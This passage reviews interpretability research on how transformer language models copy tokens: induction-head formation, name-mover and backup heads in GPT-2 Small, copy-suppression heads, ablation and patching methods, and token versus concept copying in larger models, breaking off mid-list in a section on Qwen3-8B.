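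Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window of training, and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models. Those models can still have copying heads, so the sudden change is in the ability to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, not in copying itself.

As expected, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They became worse at predicting " Potter" in the first " Mrs Potter", because " Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of " Mrs".

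These changes coincide, but coincidence does not show that induction heads cause the improvement. Apart from a few runs on a different dataset, all the models also saw the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that the key at each position could mix in the key from the position before:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A first-layer head can now recognize a position by the token before it, without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop the improvement, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence of a causal link, at least for small models, though larger ones might also have other ways to use the context.

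The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on B, the number of sequences in each update, and C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When each update uses 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, it predicts about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timing in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

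Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. If the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. If tokens recurred at 10% of positions, it was enough for the same token to follow 30% of the time. In models trained on natural text, the heads never formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, probably because such short contexts contain too few repeated pairs.

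### Attention as the last missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at the same kind of change in individual training runs. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed only in random seed. In one task, a string of digits was repeated and the model had to predict the digit that had followed it the first time.

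Each model's probability for the right digit stayed low and then jumped, but the timing varied widely between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that size does not affect the timing. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the strongest head's prefix-matching score began to rise, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model's top prediction on one prompt became correct. A larger model might form its first induction head at the same time as a small one but need less further training before its heads outweigh the other influences on the prediction.

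The study also tested whether attention was limiting the models' performance. The researchers recorded the attention patterns of a checkpoint from just after the jump on the prompt, then inserted them into the preceding checkpoint, which had not yet learned the task, without changing its weights. Inserting the patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the missing ability.

The earlier checkpoint's value and output weights could already write the correct digit once the attention was right. This agrees with the order of learning in *Birth of a Transformer*. However, the test covers only the last stretch of training before the jump, and the researchers picked the 16 heads because each had raised the probability of the correct answer on the same prompt.

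The researchers also trained small models on artificial tasks for which the best attention pattern was known. In one task, the model had to combine a few cells from fixed positions in an earlier row. Longer rows led to a longer plateau before learning, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias towards the correct positions, the models learned almost at once. These results may not apply to induction heads, which must search for matching content, because the attention patterns in these tasks depend only on position.

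### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie and colleagues used an even simpler task to work out when an attention pattern should appear abruptly. The input is a sequence of random tokens, and the correct output at each position is the previous token. For the first position, the correct output is the last token of the sequence.

Their "copy head" is thus a previous-token head, which carries the previous token forward. They train their single-layer network by giving it the correct output for every position, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Unlike an ordinary language model, the network can also attend to later tokens.

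The theory reduces the attention of this network to a mixture of two patterns:

G = c_1 (uniform pattern) + c_G (copy pattern)

The uniform pattern attends equally to all positions, so it shows which tokens are in the sequence but not their order. The copy pattern attends only to the previous position. Lavie and colleagues calculate which mixture of the two patterns is most probable for a given number of training examples, starting from a preference for small weights. That preference matters most when there is little data, and fitting the examples becomes more important as their number grows.

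They compared ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax:

| Training examples | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | contributes nothing | uniform |
| 100 | uniform | uniform |
| about 300 | copy pattern begins to appear | jumps to the copy pattern |
| 800 | copy pattern has sharpened | copy pattern |

With softmax attention, the uniform and copy solutions are separate local optima, with worse solutions between them. More data improves the copy solution, and near 300 examples it becomes better than the uniform one. The best solution therefore switches from one to the other without passing through the mixtures in between. With linear attention, the network first starts to use the uniform pattern and then shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, closely followed both predictions, although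 for linear attention the researchers kept only the runs that had reached the best solution.

The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, not over training time. A separate network was trained for each number of examples, whereas Olsson and colleagues followed the same networks as they trained. A network can learn abruptly over time without a jump of this kind, as the product of three factors above shows with its sudden fall in the loss.

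Lavie and colleagues argue that a jump like the one with softmax attention comes without warning. That conclusion does not directly apply to a single training run. In *Birth of a Transformer*, the output matrix improved rapidly on a test well before the model could predict the copied tokens accurately.

### A model with a separate copying module

If induction heads form during training because they reduce the loss, a model with an easier way to copy should develop fewer of them. Godey and Artzi tested something close to this using language models with an extra copying module at the output.

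The module scores every earlier position and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token occurs at several positions, the module adds up their probabilities. The model then mixes the result p_copy with its ordinary prediction p_LM:

p = (1 − λ) p_LM + λ p_copy, with λ = c (1 − s)

Here c is the probability the model gives to a special token that stands for copying, and s is the probability that the module selects none of the earlier positions. For example, if c is 0.5 and s is 0.2, then λ is 0.4. If the ordinary prediction gives " Ralph" 1% and the module gives it 90%, the final probability is about 37%. An ordinary copying head would have to add about 4 to the logit to produce the same increase. The module needs no OV matrix because it passes on the token at the chosen position directly.

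On random 128-token sequences whose second half repeated the first, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. The models with the module still copied better. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention did worse than random guessing on the repeated half, while its counterpart with the module was almost perfect. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can copy, at least when models differ in architecture. The count is also based only on attention, so it does not show how much each remaining head contributes to copying.

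Godey and Artzi attribute the benefit to how errors reach the rest of the network. In the gradient step for W_OV, the errors for all the tokens in the vocabulary enter only through a weighted sum of their output vectors. This sum compresses tens of thousands of numbers into a vector with the dimension of the residual stream. In a 135-million-parameter model, the compression removed over 99% of the error signal's magnitude. The copying module has one score for each earlier position instead of one for each vocabulary entry, so a much larger share of its signal gets through, especially early in a text.

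Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers stopped the module's error signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. The module also did not help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the residual stream. Ordinary models struggled even to repeat one symbol when the vocabulary was large, with only 34% accuracy at 512,000 possible symbols. This fits the slower copying that Singh and colleagues saw with more labels.

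### From toy models to language models

Researchers can use a toy model to show that a mechanism is sufficient for a task and how gradient descent learns it, because they control the data and know the right answer. Such results don't establish that a language model uses the same mechanism, since predicting real text well takes many other abilities and a larger network may copy in other ways.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found a way to test part of this gap. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, then replaced its embeddings, tokenizer and output layer and trained it on more English. It had a large head start over a model with random weights. After 30 million words of the second training, the two had perplexities of 70.9 and 88.4. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

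The researchers then wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model. They used measurements of the trained model as a guide but copied none of its weights. The new model reached 70.5, slightly better than the one that had already been trained on English. A simple mechanism described in toy models was therefore enough to produce the whole head start in a model learning real language.

The handwritten heads stored the attended token in a fixed set of directions, unrelated to the new output layer. They could find the right token and pass on its identity before any training, but the model still had to learn to turn this into a higher logit. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from the harder task, finding the token. The advantage also shrank as ordinary models formed their own induction heads. After 300 million words, the benefit of earlier training on English was within the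 range of random variation.

The real circuit had parts that the usual two-layer account leaves out. The previous-token heads relied on a constant vector from the first MLP layer, which let them attend by position and ignore the tokens. Transplanting only the previous-token and induction heads from the trained model recovered 15% of the head start. Also transplanting the entire first layer raised this to 79%.

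Toy tasks can also make copying too uniform, because in many of them the rule for finding the right token never changes. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained models on sequences in which the next token depended on the token a certain number of steps back, and that number varied between sequences. Attention-only models needed three layers to infer the number from the earlier text and copy from the right place.

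A theory that predicts how copying works and when it develops does not predict which heads will copy. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same random weights except for the embeddings, while also varying the tokenizer and data order. The three runs had no induction head in common.

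## Interventions on heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

A head with strong copying weights may still have no effect on the model's prediction. It may attend to something else in a given text, or another head may already supply the same token. For example, researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether GPT-2 Small relies on the additional name-moving heads that Elhelo and Geva found in it. To find out, they change a head's output while the model runs and measure the effect on the prediction.

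### Removing and replacing a head's output

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the output to zero, which often removes too much. For example, on every sentence of a certain kind, a head's output might encode both that a name comes next and which name it is. Later layers may rely on the first part, which is constant across those sentences, so zeroing the output can damage the model for reasons unrelated to copying. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps whatever those prompts have in common. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt.

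In activation patching, researchers run the model on a prompt and on an altered version that lacks one particular piece of information. They then repeat one of these runs, replacing one vector with the corresponding vector from the other run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that the direction of the swap determines what is tested. Putting a vector from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the information in the original vector is necessary for the behaviour. Putting the original vector into the altered run tests whether that information is enough to restore the behaviour.

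These tests can disagree. If two heads copy " Mary" and either is enough, replacing one changes little, although each could restore the answer alone.

### Name movers in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 Small to find the heads it uses for indirect object identification. In this task, the model must predict the name mentioned once ("Mary") rather than the name mentioned twice ("John"). They measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

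To find the heads that act on the output directly, they used path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement could affect the logits directly but not through any other attention head. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference.

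The first three are the name movers. On average they give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name, and the more attention a name gets, the more strongly they write in the direction of its logit. Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads would copy any name. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV weights and the unembedding matrix, and applied the final layer normalization. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit is among the five highest. Unlike the copying score of Olsson and colleagues, it doesn't depend on where the head attends.

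All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the researchers first reversed the sign of the OV weights and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these heads negative name movers because each one lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

Patching shows that the prediction depends on the name movers, and the copy score shows that they would write whichever name they attended to. Four other heads, in layers 7 and 8, determine which name that is. They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

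Two of the earlier heads are induction heads, which copy tokens on random repeated sequences. Here they contribute mainly by indicating *where* the first "John" was. Together with two heads that detect repeated tokens, they pass this position to the heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching those later heads, while patching in different names at the same positions had less than 8% of it. So a head can pass the standard tests for copying and still matter to a task for another reason.

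### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated the search with the name movers removed, they found other heads now writing the correct name, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already closely resembled name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two favoured the repeated name.

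Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their set-up, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each separately.

A rise in the backup heads' contribution doesn't prove that it helped restore the prediction, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so the change in the backup heads accounts for part of the recovery.

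The usual way to rank heads, removing them one at a time, places a backup head above another head only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gong and colleagues instead measured the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much that effect grew. This placed a backup head above another head 94% of the time. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. For other mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair. The method also requires researchers to know which heads to remove first.

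A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant, since other heads may have made up for most of a large loss. It is also hard to tell when the list of compensating heads is complete. Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when they ablated all other heads. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently, they found gaps in logit difference as large as 3.09. The full model must have ways to do the task that are missing from the circuit.

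### How head L10H7 suppresses copying

On these sentences, head 10.7 seems to make the model worse, since it lowers the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression*, which calls it L10H7, looked at the same head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. There it has a consistent and mostly helpful role, which the prompt "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

1. Layers before the head predict " love" as the next token, because it has already occurred in the text.
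2. The head's query at " and" matches the key at the earlier " love", so the head attends there.
3. The diagonal entry for " love" in the head's OV matrix is negative, so the head lowers the logit of " love". This leaves " war" more likely.

In the second step, the head looks for the token that the model is about to *predict*, whereas an induction head matches the current token. To test this in the weights, the researchers computed

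W_U W_Q^T W_K MLP_0(W_E)

where each row stands for a predicted token and each column for an earlier token in the text. The left-hand factor is the unembedding matrix because a prediction in the residual stream points along that token's output direction. For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, so a prediction of " love" draws attention to " love" more than to any other token.

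GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might just match similar vectors. But the diagonal stood out much less when the researchers used the adjusted embeddings on both sides, so the head responds specifically to predictions.

The head's behaviour is consistent with the negative diagonal in the third step. When the head attended strongly to an earlier token in OpenWebText, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. This is close to the 84.70% calculated from the weights alone for the whole vocabulary.

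To estimate how much of the head these steps explain, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared this reduced head with complete removal of the head's direct effect, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

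share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed

If, for example, removing the head shifts the model's predictions by 0.100 on average and the reduced head still leaves a shift of 0.023, the steps explain 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

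This is an unusually thorough account of one head, but the reduced head keeps the original attention weights for the tokens it still reads. The 76.9% therefore doesn't measure how well anyone could predict when or how strongly the head will act, which the researchers say they can't yet explain. When they also restricted the queries to the output directions of predicted tokens, the reduced head preserved less of the effect, so something else in the residual stream must help direct the head's attention.

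### Why suppression improves calibration

A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Copying heads can make a model overconfident, since a word that has already occurred is often a good guess but rarely certain.

Suppose the earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 95%, but it is the right next word in only 80% of such cases. If we treat all the alternatives as a single outcome, the average loss is

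−0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 = 0.64

Lowering the word's logit by about 1.6 reduces its probability to 80% and the average loss to 0.50. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.22 when the repeated word is right, but falls from 3.00 to 1.61 when it is wrong. Suppression therefore helps on average even though it makes most of these predictions slightly worse. On the "Mary" and "John" sentences, the copied name is almost always right, so a researcher sees only the increase in loss.

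*Copy Suppression* found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. Most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while L10H7 and the other negative heads do the opposite, L10H7 most of all. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has the model becoming *under*confident when L10H7 is removed. That contradicts the paper's own measurements and is probably a slip.)

The researchers also suggest that heads that suppress copying may form to restrain naive copying that the model learns early in training, rather than to improve calibration. They propose looking at training checkpoints to test this.

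### What an ablation sets free

Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery in the logit difference when researchers remove the name movers. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, so they lower its logit less. In the *Copy Suppression* experiment, these two heads account for 39% of the recovery.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. When the name movers promote a name, the backup heads attend to it less, and when that signal disappears, they attend to it more and copy it. The researchers saw both patterns when they multiplied the name movers' output weights by the query and key weights of the later heads. But removing the name's output direction from the name movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so the signal to the backup heads is mostly something else.

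Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that heads like these never switch on at all. They vary the strength λ of an upstream signal, with λ = 1 in the intact model, −1 when the signal takes its value from an opposite prompt, and 0 halfway between. They find that a later component's contribution often follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 1.0 when it is reversed. The component responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases, even though it looks like a dormant backup that has become active. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

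Most of their evidence comes from four larger models judging whether statements are true. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This result agrees with Gong and colleagues about what happens after a removal, but suggests that the name "backup" is misleading, since these heads need not detect any damage. The other three heads didn't fit, so this may not be the whole explanation even for this task.

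The same scale shows why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on one prompt and 3 on the opposite prompt. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −4. An experimenter who does this to remove the signal instead reverses it, at four times its original strength. Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 on individual prompts, especially when the two activations are close together.

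### Copying before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin looked at training checkpoints, as *Copy Suppression* had proposed, though for a different reason. They noticed that for a period early in training, Pythia models choose the wrong name more often than the right one. In a choice between the two names, the 160M model starts near 50% accuracy, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later recovers almost completely. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text falls steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

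The dip concerns only the relative ranking of the two names. At the lowest point, the model gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction is almost always something else. The dip also appeared in all nine other training runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, and it persisted with new names, new sentence templates and two-token names.

Heads that copy the repeated name may be harming the model's performance. Replacing their outputs with their outputs on another prompt isn't a reliable test of this, because the other prompt introduces its own name. For example, if the correct answer is "Mary" and the other prompt repeats "Mary", the replacement outputs will promote "Mary" and the model's performance will improve, even if the original outputs did no harm.

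Dahiya and Blondin avoided this with what they call control means. They replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats, with the names in both orders, so the replacement didn't carry any particular name. They chose the heads on one set of prompts, then built the averages and measured the effect on two further sets that shared no names or templates with each other. The replacement improved the logit difference at the lowest point of all three official models and of a fourth model, used for its more frequent checkpoints. The gain in the fourth model was 0.18.

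| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Gain in logit difference from replacing the copying heads' outputs | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Later suppressing head's attention to the second mention, lowest point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same head's attention, end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Logit difference, lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
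| Logit difference with the mature head transplanted | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference, end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered by the transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

The gain could still come from lowering the repeated name's score while a third name overtakes both. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated name, all four estimates were positive, but only those for the official 160M and 410M models were clearly above zero. In the official 160M model, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09 on a separate test, while none of 200 sets of heads with similar attention and output had an effect above 0.06. In the fourth model, the best of the matched sets had almost as large an effect as the selected heads.

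The evidence that the heads copy names comes from the value-vector swap described earlier, not from these results. The swap deliberately substitutes another name at the first mention of the repeated name. In the 160M model, it lowered the original name's logit by 2.03 and raised the substituted name's by 2.26.

They also tested whether models give a name an extra boost for appearing twice. If so, two mentions would raise the name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they raised it by less in every model. A linear classifier could detect repeated names from the residual stream. Removing the direction it used made the 160M model worse, with accuracy falling as low as 23.0%, so this direction isn't the source of the error.

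The heads that later correct the mistake are barely active at this stage. In each mature model, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose replacement did the most harm, then traced it back through training. In the 160M model, at the lowest point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Over the same interval, its direct effect on that name's logit fell from −0.03 to −1.34, and it reached −6.22 by the end of training.

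To test whether learning this head was enough to fix the problem, they copied its mature query, key, value and output weights into each model at its lowest point. All three models then preferred the correct name on average. The transplant recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in the logit difference over the rest of training, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by up to 16 left accuracy below 50%, so the head had to learn something new.

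The rest of the improvement must come from other components. In the 410M model, transplanting eight heads that write the correct name as well raised the recovery to 88%. The mature 160M model still chose correctly 78% of the time with its suppressing head replaced.

In these models, harmful copying appears before suppression. We would expect this order if negative heads form to restrain naive copying, but the order alone can't establish that the copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin leave that question open and note that answering it would require experiments that change the training itself.

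The comparison with L10H7 is also loose. L10H7 suppresses whichever token earlier layers predict, which on these sentences is the correct name, while the Pythia heads suppress the repeated name, which helps the model predict the correct one. The Pythia heads' attention patterns alone don't show whether they respond to an earlier prediction as L10H7 does.

A similar order appeared in two GPT-2 models trained separately by another group. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. The heads differed between the two runs.

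### Many circuits with a shared core

Most of these experiments begin with a few heads and a task about names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead used an automatic search to find everything that Pythia models need for plain copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model must produce the target. Induction heads perform this kind of task.

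For each connection between components, the search replaces the value passing along it with the value from a prompt where the repeated words are random. If the output hardly changes, the search deletes the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit. The researchers ran this search on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

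The circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest model, two circuits found with words from different frequency ranges shared only 37% of their combined connections, but two found with words from the same range shared only 38%. The low overlap is therefore not evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Circuits also worked well on words from ranges other than the one used to find them.

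When the researchers kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, this shared core reached at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. A stricter core, limited to connections found in all five conditions, still contained most of the expected heads. In the 1.4B model, it included all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the target, as induction heads should. Heads that attend to the previous token were also much more common among the heads in this core than elsewhere.

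However, the strict core was not enough to copy reliably. It recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The likely reason is redundancy, as with the backup name movers. When a large model has several routes for the same information, the search may keep different routes on different runs, so few connections are kept in every run. A head missing from a circuit may therefore still copy, and the model may still use it.

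These results also depend on the kind of ablation. When the researchers set the deleted connections to zero instead of using values from the altered prompt, the circuits of the three largest models fell to near-zero accuracy. The results depend, too, on whether a circuit is a list of heads or a list of connections. In the 1.4B model, keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. So a list of heads can seem to account for copying even when the connections identified between them are far from sufficient.

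## Copying in larger language models

Most of the detailed studies of single heads used GPT-2 Small or the smaller Pythia models. Models with seven billion parameters have about a thousand heads each, and some of these heads also copy single tokens. But these models often have to reproduce something larger than a token, such as a name split into several tokens or the meaning of a word in another language.

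### Copying a token and copying a word

Llama-2 7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a text repeats the word, an ordinary induction head attends to each of these tokens in turn and copies it. Copying tokens this way can't produce a translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens and may have none in common.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They compared copying token by token to reading a word by sounding out its letters, and copying whole words to reading by recognizing the word. One patient who could no longer sound out words after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

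Their test prompts have two halves:

x_1 … x_n c_1 … c_m (new line) x_1 … x_n c_1

The x's are random tokens, and the c's are the pieces of a name or other phrase. The model should continue with c_2. In a corrupted version, the researchers replaced the first half with other random tokens, so the prompt had no earlier copy of the phrase. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token before the final c_1, they replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt. The head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of c_2, averaged over 1,024 phrases.

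At that last random token, the model is predicting c_1, and it predicts c_2 one step later. A head that raises the probability of c_2 from there must carry information about more than the next token. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the phrase with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

"The Dual-Route Model of Induction" scores every head in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B on concept copying and token copying. The two scores are not correlated, and few heads rank near the top on both. Concept copiers are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token copiers are more scattered and more common in late layers. Concept copiers don't seem to copy arbitrary sequences of tokens. When the phrase was a random sequence, the largest effect of any head on its second token was at most a third as large as with a meaningful phrase.

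The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token copiers attend to "window" and concept copiers attend to "ane". A position in a transformer can't use later tokens, so "ane" is the first position where the model can represent the whole word. In Llama-2 7B, the token copying score correlates with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlates with attention to the last token of a phrase at 0.44. The division isn't clean for every head, since head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words.

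Concept copiers don't fit the definition of a copying head used so far. If a head attends to "ane" and this helps the model write "window", the diagonal entry of M for "ane" doesn't capture that effect. The concept copying score also doesn't show that the head directly raises any logit, because the head's output is one position too early to affect the prediction of c_2 unless a later head moves it forward. The eigenvalue score and MAPS both test how single tokens affect the logits, so either could miss a concept copier completely.

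### What happens without each kind of head

To see what the two kinds of head do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, which the models had to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages over random documents. In Llama-2 7B, the results were:

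| Task | Without concept copiers | Without token copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | little change | fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translating words | large drop | little change |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | large drop | little change |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it still succeeds when one is missing. A test that used only English words would have suggested that neither group of heads matters, just as removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small seemed to do little harm. Llama-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token copiers was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker when words were single tokens, so token copiers may help with translation in that case.

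Without its top 32 token copiers, Llama-2 7B paraphrased a literary sentence that it was supposed to repeat, writing "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines" and leaving out a phrase. After the same intervention, Llama-3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension instead of copying it. The researchers chose 32 because removing many more heads stopped the copying altogether, so the examples show that this kind of paraphrasing can happen, but not how often it does.

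Another experiment tested what concept copiers write. The researchers took one prompt that asks for a translation of "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another that asks for a translation of a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they moved the outputs of the top 80 concept copiers from the first prompt to the second, Llama-2 7B tended to give the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the word's meaning but not its language. Moving the outputs of function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, changed the language but not the word. The two groups overlap, though, because in each of the two Llama models a single head ranks first in both groups.

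Concept copying extends the account of copying in small models. A concept-copying head passes on a meaning instead of a token, and later layers have to convert that meaning into words.

### Choosing the right pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied the distinction between concept copying and token copying to pronoun choice. A text introduces a technician as "he" and then a customer as "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The researchers expected concept copying to retrieve the technician together with "he", and token copying to repeat the latest pronoun, "she", which is wrong here.

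They searched for both kinds of head by moving outputs between two versions of the text with the sentences in different orders. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on 50 new examples. For concept copying, a few heads made a large difference in most models:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 94% | 16% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 80% | 16% |
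| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 98% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 100% | 96% |

Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. An accuracy of 16% is also below the one third expected from guessing among "he", "she" and "they", so the two smaller OLMo models must have favored a wrong pronoun. Llama-3.1 8B is the exception, since its small loss in accuracy was no larger than the loss from removing random heads.

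The researchers found no such small group for token copying. OLMo-2 1B's accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after they removed 72 heads, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. Removing heads raised accuracy in two other models, from 46% to 90% in Qwen2.5 7B (one head removed) and from 48% to 76% in Llama-3.1 8B (21 heads removed). The paper reports a 40-point gain for Llama, which doesn't match these accuracies. Trinley and colleagues conclude that a localized concept route competes with a token route spread over many heads.

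The paper's example sentences cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. In the token copying example, the latest pronoun in the source text is "he", but heads score higher for raising the probability of "she", so a head that repeats the latest pronoun would score badly. In both examples, a head that raises the probability of the pronoun mentioned first would score best. If the experiments followed the examples, the search for token copiers could easily have missed them.

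The evidence for concept copying is stronger, because removing those heads clearly prevents most of the models from choosing the right pronoun. But the heads may not be the same kind that Feucht and colleagues found. A pronoun is a single token, and nobody tested whether these heads also carry the later tokens of long words. The technician in the example is a "he" both in the text and by stereotype, so a head might supply the pronoun from an association learned in training instead of copying it. The researchers count both possibilities as part of the concept route.

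### Copying a name in Qwen3-8B

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* examines which layers do the copying, without trying to identify individual heads. The researchers studied Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers with 32 heads each. A typical prompt states that Einstein is a friend and then asks for the friend's name. They used 100 names in five such prompts.

In one experiment, the last position of the prompt could read the name only within a fixed window of layers. This took three runs:

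1. They ran the prompt with the name up to the start of the window and saved the vector at the name's position.
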